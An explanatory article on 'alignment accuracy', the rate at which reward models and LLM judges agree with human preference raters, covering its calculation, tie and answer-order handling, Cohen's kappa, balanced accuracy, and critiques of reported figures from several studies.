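# Alignment accuracy: measuring how often reward models and AI judges agree with human preference raters

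## What alignment accuracy measures and how it is calculated

Alignment accuracy is the proportion of comparisons in which an AI evaluator and a human rater prefer the same answer. The evaluator is used in place of human raters to choose between two answers to the same request. If its choice matches the rater's in 78 of 100 comparisons, its alignment accuracy is 78%.

Two kinds of model serve as evaluators. A reward model is trained to give an output a numerical score reflecting human preference. A judge is a language model prompted to say which of two outputs is better. Both came into wide use because building a chatbot takes more comparisons than people can cheaply supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a language model's answers, developers train a reward model to predict those choices, and the language model then learns by trial and error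 to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A judge can replace the people in the first step, and the method is then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* and estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

That saving is only worthwhile if the cheap labels resemble the expensive ones, and researchers usually check this with alignment accuracy. They also use it to choose between candidate judges and to test a reward model before using it in training. "Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing on AI safety, referring only to agreement about which of two texts is better. An evaluator can agree with the raters for reasons they would not recognise.

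### Comparisons, raters and labels

The unit of measurement is a pair of outputs for the same prompt. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw queries from their own ChatGPT history, with two responses side by side. One response drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. The participant marked the response they preferred as "much better" or "slightly better", or called the two about the same. Screening out careless answers left 821 judgments from 87 people, with 673 favouring one response and 148 ties.

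The recorded preference on a pair is its label. A label usually omits how strongly the rater preferred one response, so "much better" and "slightly better" are recorded the same way. It may come from one person or from several whose votes are combined, most often by majority. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of preference datasets at the time either used a single rater per pair or released only the combined labels. Such data doesn't distinguish pairs on which raters would agree unanimously from pairs on which they would split evenly.

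The rater pool is the group of people who supply the labels. In the memory study, these were users judging answers to their own questions. Other pools may consist of crowdworkers following written instructions, specialists in a field, or visitors to a public website. None of these groups supplies labels that are correct in the way an answer to an arithmetic problem is. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two reasonable annotators may disagree, that a rater may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, and that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Alignment accuracy treats the labels as correct anyway, so an evaluator's score rises if it shares the raters' preference for longer responses and falls if it catches a confident error they missed.

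### How an evaluator reaches a verdict

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra component on top that turns its reading of a prompt and an output into a single number. To learn those numbers from comparisons, developers need an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the chance that a rater prefers output 1 is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

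$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Scores of 2.3 and 1.9 give output 1 a probability of about 0.60, and so do scores of 12.3 and 11.9, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A lead of 2 points gives a probability of about 0.88. Developers train the model to raise the probability it assigns to the preferred output in each labelled pair. The penalty on a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the model is confident and correct, and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction.

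A judge needs no training on preferences. Lee and colleagues prompted theirs with an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, the text with its two candidate outputs, and finally the words "Preferred Response=". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to sum to one. Raw probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30, for instance, become 0.6 and 0.4. They ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since the order can sway a judge. In some runs, they had the judge write out its reasoning about the two candidates before choosing.

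Other researchers derive the verdict indirectly. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of AI agents that simulate caregivers, the judge scored each response separately and the researchers derived the preference from the difference in scores. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), each judge ranked six summaries at once, and the researchers converted each ranking into fifteen pairwise preferences. With any of these methods, researchers can compare the evaluator's preference between two outputs with a label.

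### The calculation

The name "alignment accuracy" comes from Lee and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in September 2023. They defined it as

$$z_{acc} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p^H_i\Big]$$

$D$ is the number of pairs, $P^{AI}_{i,j}$ is the judge's probability for output $j$ of pair $i$, and $p^H_i$ records which output the human preferred. The arg max selects the output with the higher probability, so a soft preference of (0.6, 0.4) becomes the hard choice (1, 0). The bracket equals 1 if that choice matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of these values over the dataset.

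An invented set of ten pairs shows the arithmetic.

| Pair | Judge's probability for output 1 | Judge's choice | Human label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.49 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

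The judge matched the human preference on seven of the ten pairs, so its alignment accuracy is 70%. Pairs 1 and 2 each count as one match, although the judge was nearly certain about the first and nearly undecided about the second. The score would have dropped to 60% if the judge's probability on pair 2 had been 0.49, and risen to 80% if its probability on pair 7 had been 0.51. Lowering its probability on pair 8 from 0.97 to 0.52 would not have changed the score, because the judge would still have chosen the wrong answer, though with much less confidence.

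A second judge that makes the same ten choices but gives only 0.51 to whichever output it picks also has an alignment accuracy of 70%. The first judge gives the human's favourite an average probability of 0.64 and the second gives it 0.50, so by that measure the first is clearly better. The training penalty described above, the negative logarithm, favours the second judge. It averages 0.697 for the first judge and 0.685 for the second, where lower is better and a judge that always answered 0.5 would get 0.693. Half of the first judge's total penalty comes from pair 8. Which judge is preferable depends on whether a confident mistake does more harm than an unconfident one in the intended use, and alignment accuracy counts both the same.

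Li (2026) makes the same point more generally in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, writing that a count of agreements "discards preference strength". Li's alternative is to average the margin, which is the score of the preferred output minus the score of the rejected one. This keeps information about preference strength, but the average depends on the scale of the scores, so two evaluators with different scales are hard to compare. A few extreme pairs can also dominate the average. The plain count has neither problem, which probably explains some of its popularity.

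For a reward model the calculation is shorter. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, define reward model accuracy as the rate at which the chosen output receives a higher score than the rejected one:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i, y_i^{+}) > r(x_i, y_i^{-})\big]$$

with $y_i^{+}$ for the output that the label favours and $y_i^{-}$ for the other. Under the Bradley-Terry formula an output has a probability above one half exactly when its score is the higher of the two, so picking the higher score and picking the larger probability come to the same choice. Leaving aside ties, the two definitions describe one metric.

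### Accuracy as a probability

An average over a dataset is an estimate of something, and it helps to say of what. Draw a pair at random from the kind of pairs that matter, and draw a rater at random from the pool. Alignment accuracy is then the probability that the evaluator and this rater prefer the same output:

$$A = \Pr_{\text{pair},\ \text{rater}}\big[\text{evaluator's choice} = \text{rater's choice}\big]$$

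Li gives a similar formula, in which each randomly drawn pair is already labeled, and stresses that the result is always relative to a stated source of preferences and a stated distribution of pairs. When the rater is also drawn at random, the chance of a match on any single pair equals the share of the rater pool that agrees with the evaluator, so alignment accuracy is the average of that share over all pairs.

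An evaluator's alignment accuracy depends on both the rater pool and the set of pairs, so a reported figure is incomplete unless it specifies both. Suppose 90% of one rater pool agrees with an evaluator's choice on one pair and 60% agrees with its choice on another. Its accuracy for that pool is the average, 75%. If 70% and 30% of a second pool agreed with the same choices, its accuracy for that pool would be 50%. Changing the mix of pairs also changes the result. If four in every five pairs were like the first and the rest were like the second, accuracy for the original pool would be 84%.

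In published tests, reward models' accuracy has varied with the type of comparison. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model trained on more than five million human preferences by Arena, which runs a public site for comparing chatbots. On pairs with a clear human winner, it predicted the winner 87.5% of the time for mathematics, 74.2% for everyday queries, 73.9% for coding and 71.5% for a mixed group of specialist questions. Liu and colleagues found larger differences in older models. Beaver-7B, an openly available reward model, scored 61.8% on one set of comparisons about harmlessness and 25.4% on one about helpfulness, where reversing its verdicts would have made it far more accurate.

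Whether a study scores a judge against individual votes or the majority vote also affects which probability it estimates. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) collected verdicts on 120 pairs from each of five raters and scored every judge against all 600 verdicts, which amounts to drawing raters at random. It had excluded a sixth rater, who agreed with the others less than they agreed among themselves, and this narrowed the pool slightly. The caregiver study collected three votes on each of 400 pairs and scored its judge against the majority. A judge that sides with two raters out of three earns a full point under the majority rule but, on average, two thirds of a point under random drawing, so a table that includes both percentages should note the difference.

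### What Lee and colleagues found in 2023

Lee and colleagues used the metric to choose which model would supply the training labels and how to prompt it. Their judges came from PaLM 2, a family of Google language models released in 2023 and long since superseded. They measured alignment accuracy on three tasks, with 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs for each: summaries of Reddit posts, helpful replies in a conversation, and harmless replies in a conversation. For the summaries, they used only pairs on which the human raters had been confident.

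Model size made the largest difference. On summarization, the smallest of the three models reached 62.7%, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%. The comparison is fair because all three were tested on the same pairs and labels, but it covers only one family of models, and the smallest was also by far the most affected by the order of the two summaries.

The wording of the prompt mattered much less. The table gives the percentages for the largest model under some of the prompts they tried.

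| Prompt | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 76.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| Short instruction, reasoning first | 77.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Short instruction, two worked examples | 75.7 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Detailed instruction | 77.4 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| Detailed instruction, reasoning first | 78.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 |

Switching from the short instruction to the best prompt for each task raised accuracy by 1.9 points on summarization, 1.3 on helpfulness and 2.7 on harmlessness. (The paper's text gives the last gain as 1.7, which doesn't match its table.) Written reasoning added a little over one point when used with the short instruction, but almost nothing on the two dialogue tasks when used with the detailed one. Worked examples helped only on harmlessness. On summarization, adding eight of them to the detailed instruction lowered the judge's accuracy from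 77.4% to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen poor examples, the researchers ran the one-example prompt ten times with a different random example each time. The best run reached 76.1%, no better than giving no example.

The summarization and helpfulness tasks had different pairs and different raters, and the roughly nine-point gap between their best results may be due as much to those differences as to the judge. The table therefore does not show that the judge was better at summaries than at conversation. Later judges do not necessarily score higher. In the 2026 memory study, a prompted judge matched the participants' choices only 59.6% of the time, on 291 pairs for which the participants had expressed a strong preference.

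### Other names, and the metric in 2026

Few papers use the name "alignment accuracy", so a search for it will miss most of the evidence. Lee and colleagues headed their results "AI labeler alignment" but used "pairwise accuracy" in an appendix on reward models, where they reported 79.3% on summarization for a reward model trained on human labels and 74.2% for one trained on AI labels. Liu and colleagues use "reward model accuracy", the memory study uses "preference prediction accuracy", and the study of summaries uses "pairwise agreement". Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe how often a language model "agrees with human preference" and call that a basic quantity in many evaluation tasks.

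Metrics that share a name or formula can measure different things. The "exact agreement rate" in *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, counts a tie as a third possible verdict, which makes a match harder to achieve. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an "exact match rate" between a judge's scores and the majority vote of human annotators, so it compares scores rather than preferences between pairs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applies the standard pairwise formula to 24 reward models, the best of which reached 69.97%. However, no rater chose the preferred outputs in its dataset. The researchers had language models write each prompt to suit one particular output, then counted that output as the right answer. The result therefore measures how well a reward model follows a stated preference, and only indirectly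 how often it agrees with people.

"Ranking accuracy" is the most likely of these terms to mislead. Chen and colleagues use it to mean how often a language model is more likely to write the preferred output than the rejected one. This measures the model's own writing, and they distinguish it from the accuracy of a reward model. Most of the chatbots they tested scored below 60%, but that is weak evidence of how well the same models would perform as judges.

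The calculation is routine, whatever name it goes by. The drug-discovery study used its match rate, together with a second agreement statistic, to pick Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for the rest of its evaluation. The caregiver study reported that its judge gave the same label as the human majority on 81.3% of pairs, to support using the judge to compare systems at a scale that human raters could not cover. The memory study used the metric to rank evaluators. Its own reward model, trained on the participants' choices, reached 72.8%, compared with 59.6% for the prompted judge and an average of 58.8% for existing reward models.

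## Ties, answer order and agreement by chance

Alignment accuracy is easy to calculate when the rater and the evaluator both pick one answer from every pair. But raters often call a tie, and so do judges whose prompt allows one. On some pairs, a judge may also pick whichever answer comes first. Researchers have to decide how to count these cases, and their decision can change a judge's score by 20 points or more.

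### Agreement with and without ties

Language models came into wide use as judges after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of GPT-4 and other models with human votes from two sources. For MT-Bench, six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 raters, most of them graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The other source was a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply.

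The researchers defined agreement between two types of voters as the probability that a randomly drawn voter of each type would cast the same vote on a randomly drawn comparison. For agreement among humans, the two voters must be different people. Agreement between GPT-4 and human experts is the same as alignment accuracy with a randomly drawn rater, except that a vote can also be a tie.

Agreement was calculated in two ways. The first keeps every vote and treats a tie as a third verdict, so two voters choosing at random would agree a third of the time. The second keeps only comparisons in which both voters chose a side, so agreement by chance rises to one half. These are the results for the first part of each MT-Bench question, with the number of votes in brackets.

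| Voters | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 and a human expert | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two human experts | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |

Most later papers quote the right-hand column, where GPT-4 appears to agree with the experts more than they agree with each other. The 19-point difference between GPT-4's two figures comes entirely from the counting rule.

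In more than two thirds of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the experts, one side chose a winner and the other called a tie. Zheng and colleagues do not give this breakdown, but it follows from their figures, give or take a few votes for rounding. GPT-4 and the experts matched on about 886 of the 1,343 comparisons, choosing the same winner in about 730 and both calling a tie in the other 156. Of the roughly 457 disagreements, 328 were between a winner and a tie, and only 129 were between opposite winners.

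It is reasonable to leave out pairs that human raters called ties, because the raters expressed no preference for the judge to match, and a reward model learns from pairs with a preferred answer. But if the judge's own ties are left out too, the score doesn't reflect how often the judge fails to choose. If a developer wants 10,000 pairs labeled and the judge calls 4,000 of them ties, the developer gets only 6,000 preference labels, however accurate those are.

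### How dropping ties hides abstention

The Chatbot Arena results show the effect. All three judges in the table were compared with nearly the same 3,000 human votes. The last column is the accuracy without ties multiplied by the number of votes that remained, then divided by the total number of votes.

| Judge | With ties | Without ties | Votes left without ties | Chose the same winner as the human |
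|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 1,944 of 3,066 | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 1,567 of 3,061 | 42% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 1,475 of 3,062 | 40% |

The three judges look about equally good when ties are excluded, but when ties are included, GPT-4 leads by ten points or more, and GPT-3.5 and Claude swap places. The number of human ties was practically the same for every judge, so the difference in the fourth column must come from the judges. Claude reached a usable verdict on about 470 fewer comparisons than GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues noted this, describing GPT-4 as "more affirmative" and less affected by answer order, and the other two as good judges when they gave a definite verdict.

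Judges in 2026 can abstain far more than that if the prompt encourages it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied prompts that tell a judge to ignore citations and other signs of scholarship. These prompts address a real bias. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with added citations 86% of the time on one set of pairs whose content was otherwise the same. To see what else a stricter prompt would do, the researchers built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct, but the one with citations omitted or weakened a step in its supporting evidence. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs.

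The researchers then tried five prompts of increasing strictness. Under the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 79.0%, and both called a tie on the rest. Under the fifth, which the researchers intended as a stress test, those two chose the better answer only 11% to 15% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 2% of the time. The judges hardly ever chose the weaker answer, so an accuracy that leaves out ties would be close to 100% for all three under the strictest prompt, even though they called most pairs ties.

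A high tie rate can still be appropriate, since a tie is the correct verdict when two answers differ only in their citations. Zhao and colleagues also built 100 pairs with differences so slight that at least one annotator called a tie on 96 of them. The judges' tie rates of 96% to 100% on these pairs under the middle prompts were reasonable. A tie is an error only when the raters see a difference that the judge does not report. A study therefore has to give the judge's tie rate separately for pairs where the raters had a preference and pairs where they had none.

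### When the verdict depends on the order

Many of the ties in the 2023 results came from conflicting verdicts rather than from judges calling two answers equal. Zheng and colleagues ran each judge twice on every pair, once in each order, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. In a separate test, they had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed judges the resulting pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 chose consistently on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude on 24%. Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts favored whichever answer came first.

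That test was deliberately hard, and the size of the effect depends on the pair. In Zheng and colleagues' appendix, GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding pairs but on only 36% of humanities pairs and 42% of writing pairs. It was consistent on 67.5% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and Claude, which were close in quality, and on 98.8% of pairs between GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Removing inconsistent verdicts therefore removes mostly close pairs, so accuracy is measured on the easier pairs that remain.

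Newer judges change their verdicts less often when the answer order is swapped, but they vary widely. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 17 judges on MT-Bench in both orders. The verdict flipped on 10% of pairs on average, ranging from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19% for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, the average was 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 flipped on only about 2% of those pairs, and GPT-4o-mini on 38%. The researchers switched off or limited step-by-step reasoning to make the judges comparable, so the rates may differ when judges can reason at length.

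Answer order doesn't affect reward models because, as *JudgeBench* (2024) points out, they score each response independently. Exact ties are also rare, because the scores are usually long decimals. A judge that grades each answer alone also avoids order effects, but its grades tie more often. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade single answers out of ten, equal grades were common. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with experts 60% of the time, against 66% when it compared the answers side by side. Without ties, agreement was 85% for both methods.

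Researchers have several ways to score a judge that compares two answers and changes its verdict when their order is swapped. The choice of method can greatly affect the judge's measured accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters have a clear preference on each of 100 pairs. A judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 80 of them and matches the raters on 68 of those 80. On the other 20, it picks whichever answer comes first.

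| Rule | Matches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the flipped pairs | 68 of 80 | 85% |
| Call them ties, and count a tie as a miss | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Call them ties, and count a tie as half a match | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| Run each pair once, in random order | 78 of 100 on average | 78% |
| Run each pair once, preferred answer always first | 88 of 100 | 88% |
| Run each pair once, preferred answer always second | 68 of 100 | 68% |

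The same judge scores anywhere from 68% to 88%. The last two rows show the most dangerous error, because a dataset that stores the preferred answer in the first column will produce the 88% unless someone shuffles the answer order. Randomizing the order removes the distortion from the average and doesn't require judging each pair twice. Zheng and colleagues suggested it for large studies, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts would have changed if the answers had been swapped.

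Another option is to average the judge's probabilities over the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did. Suppose the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The verdict flips, but the average is 0.65, so the answer wins. Averaging gives every pair a label, and when the two verdicts conflict, the label follows the more confident one. In the earlier example, the judge's accuracy with averaging could be anywhere from 68% to 88%. Averaging would beat random order only if the judge tended to be more confident in the order that gave the right verdict. It also requires the judge's probabilities, which many companies do not provide.

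Making a judge more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Zheng and colleagues added three worked examples to GPT-4's prompt, its consistency on the similar answers rose from 65% to 77.5%, but its agreement with human experts stayed about the same.

### Cohen's kappa

A judge that tosses a coin has an alignment accuracy of 50% when there are two options, so a score of 60% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect agreement. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. The largest possible improvement on chance is $1 - p_e$, and kappa is the fraction of it that the judge achieves:

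$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Chance here has a specific meaning. It is the agreement that two voters would reach if each kept using the verdicts as often as they do now, but without any connection between one voter's choices and the other's. If the raters give verdict $k$ with frequency $h_k$ and the judge gives it with frequency $j_k$, then

$$p_e = \sum_k h_k\, j_k$$

For alignment accuracy in its usual form, the verdicts are "first output" and "second output". If researchers randomize the order, the raters' preferred output comes first about half the time, so $h_1 = h_2 = \tfrac12$. Chance agreement is then

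$$p_e = \tfrac12 j_1 + \tfrac12 j_2 = \tfrac12(j_1 + j_2) = \tfrac12$$

whatever the judge's own habits are, because its two frequencies must add up to 1. Putting one half into the formula for kappa gives

$$\kappa = \frac{A - \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 2A - 1$$

where $A$ is the alignment accuracy. An accuracy of 85% is a kappa of 0.70, and 75% is a kappa of 0.50. Kappa ranks judges exactly as accuracy does and adds no information. It only moves the zero point, which helps readers who might take 60% for a good score.

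Without randomization, kappa can become useless as a measure of agreement. Suppose the preferred output always comes first. Then $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so chance agreement equals $j_1$, the frequency with which the judge chooses the first output. The judge is right exactly when it chooses the first output, so its accuracy is also $j_1$. The numerator is therefore zero, and kappa is 0 whether the judge is right 55% or 95% of the time. Norman and colleagues found this problem with RewardBench, a set of chosen and rejected responses that the usual software loads with every chosen response in first position. Kappa was 0.000 for every judge. After they randomized the order, it was between 0.62 and 0.90.

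Kappa also falls when one verdict is much more common than the others. This matters less for pairs than for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an AI agent broke a rule. If a human flags violations in two of 100 runs and the judge flags two different runs, they agree on 96 runs, but chance agreement is $0.98^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.9608$, so kappa is about −0.02. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others, where nearly all runs had no violation and raw agreement was high. These low values correctly reflect that the judge has shown no ability to find the rare cases, but they depend on a handful of verdicts.

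Some researchers leave kappa out for this reason. Zhao and colleagues report a variant, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, alongside raw agreement between their annotators. In their results, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, so 96% agreement becomes 0.92 however unevenly the verdicts are split. This is the same formula as for two balanced options, because chance agreement is fixed at one half instead of estimated from the data.

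Researchers who set a minimum level of agreement need to specify the statistic. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, planned to accept any judge with an agreement of at least 0.7 on 100 hand-scored items, without naming the measure. Each item asked whether a disaster report contained a type of information fully, partly or not at all. All four judges passed on raw agreement, but only Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on kappa. Its kappa was 0.799 and its raw agreement was 0.910, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.55. At that level of chance agreement, a judge needs a raw agreement of nearly 0.87 to reach a kappa of 0.7, so the threshold is much stricter when applied to kappa than to raw agreement.

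### The gap between accuracy and kappa in 21 judges

Norman and colleagues argued more broadly that raw agreement misleads people about judges. Their study is the largest of its kind, with about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and nine providers, collected in March and April 2026. The judges evaluated 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. For each judge, they calculated the share of verdicts that matched the human label ("exact match") and subtracted Cohen's kappa.

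On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its exact match score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and an exact match score of 0.849. The researchers called this gap "kappa deflation" and attributed it to chance agreement. They wrote that MT-Bench has three possible labels in balanced proportions, so chance agreement is about one third, and an exact match of 0.80 to 0.85 corresponds to a kappa near 0.48.

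The arithmetic doesn't support this. With chance at one third, an exact match of 0.85 gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.775$$

For kappa to fall to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 0.71. Two voters who choose each of two verdicts at the same rate would reach that level only if both chose one verdict about 82% of the time, which is far from an even split.

The paper's definitions suggest a better explanation, which is that the two statistics cover different comparisons. Exact match excludes every comparison that the human called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, since its description mentions no such exclusion and the appendix lists the MT-Bench labels as A, B and tie.

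A rough reconstruction bears this out. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, scored judges on 2,568 of roughly 3,300 human votes from MT-Bench. If the missing votes were ties, they made up about 22%. Take 1,000 comparisons with 220 human ties, and a judge that never calls a tie and is right on 85% of the rest. It matches the human on 663 comparisons. Its exact match without ties is 663 out of 780, or 85%, while its agreement over all 1,000 is 66.3%. The judge chooses each output half the time and the raters prefer each 39% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.39, and

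$$\kappa = \frac{0.663 - 0.39}{1 - 0.39} \approx 0.45$$

The seven judges in the study with an exact match of 0.84 or more had kappas between 0.44 and 0.51. The 2023 results are similar, since GPT-4's 66% agreement with ties included gives a kappa of 0.49 if chance agreement is one third. Pairing "85%" with "0.48" therefore compares an accuracy that excludes ties with a kappa that includes them. In the reconstruction, about half of the 40-point gap comes from including ties and half from correcting for chance.

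Norman and colleagues also found smaller gaps on the other two benchmarks and attributed the pattern to label balance, writing that balanced labels "raise expected-by-chance agreement". Balanced labels lower it, because chance agreement between two voters with the same verdict rates is lowest when all verdicts are equally common. With two verdicts, it is 0.50 at 50% each and 0.82 at 90% and 10%. With three, it is 0.33 when they are equally common and 0.66 at 80%, 10% and 10%.

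The judges' error rates explain the gaps between accuracy and kappa more simply. With two options in random order, kappa is $2A - 1$, where $A$ is accuracy, so the gap is $A - (2A - 1) = 1 - A$, the error rate. The averages over the 21 judges fit this closely on the two benchmarks without ties.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Average error rate | Average gap between exact match and kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
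| RewardBench | 91% | 9% | 10 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21% | 24 points |
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17% | 39 points |

The gap is small on RewardBench because the judges made few mistakes. It exceeds the error rate by a wide margin only on MT-Bench, the benchmark with ties.

The low kappas on MT-Bench are still valid. They measure how well judges reproduce three-way human verdicts, including ties, and they can rank judges differently from exact match, which the two-option kappa cannot. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked sixth of 21 on exact match but thirteenth on kappa, perhaps because it handled the human ties poorly. But a kappa near 0.48 is hard to interpret on its own. The human experts in the 2023 study agreed with each other on 63% to 67% of comparisons with ties, which gives kappas of roughly 0.45 to 0.5 by the same formula. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026)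 reports a judge's raw agreement and kappa, and compares each with the same statistic calculated between human experts.

### Repeatability and rank shifts

The rest of Norman and colleagues' results do not depend on their account of chance. They ran each judge three to five times on the same items and measured how well its verdicts agreed from run to run. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it also had the largest position bias. When each pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, and Qwen's share was 19 percentage points away from half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points. They call this a paradox, but high repeatability rules out only random noise in the verdicts, not a consistent bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would repeat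 itself perfectly and match the raters half the time.

Length had almost no influence on the verdicts. Under the one prompt the study used, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01 for every judge.

Eleven of the 21 judges also moved by four or more positions in the kappa ranking between MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. This is partly because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are close together, so small differences can produce large jumps in rank. They span 13.5 points from best to worst, against 60 points on JudgeBench, and the judges ranked eighth to fifteenth on MT-Bench are within two points of each other. The benchmarks also measure different things. JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct, while MT-Bench labels record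 which one people preferred, so a judge's rank on JudgeBench is weak evidence of its alignment accuracy.

Norman and colleagues recommend that developers swap the order of the answers, repeat the runs, use at least two benchmarks and report kappa as the main result. The first three recommendations are well founded. The fourth makes little difference when there are two options in random order, because kappa and raw agreement can then be calculated from each other. When the data include ties, knowing how the study counted them is more useful than either number.

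### Balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose a different remedy for lopsided labels. Their subject is a judge that examines one response at a time and decides, for example, whether it violates a safety policy. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of real violations that the judge catches and the share of acceptable responses that it passes:

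$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations a judge catches and the share of acceptable responses it passes, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%, however rare violations are. In one case, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of them and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while another caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. A judge that passed everything would have had a plain accuracy of nearly 92%, higher than either.

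Their reason for preferring the first judge comes from what developers do with such verdicts, which is to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a fraction $x$ of a model's responses are violations. The judge will flag a fraction $y$, made up of the violations it catches and the acceptable responses it flags by mistake:

$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1 - x)$$

TPR is the sensitivity and FPR is one minus the specificity. If two models differ in their true rates by $\Delta x$, the judge reports a difference of $(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\Delta x$. The multiplier is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The first judge has a J of 0.61, so a true difference of 10 points between two models appears as about 6, and with the second judge it appears as about 5. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices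 among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that was best at ranking models in 75% of cases, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

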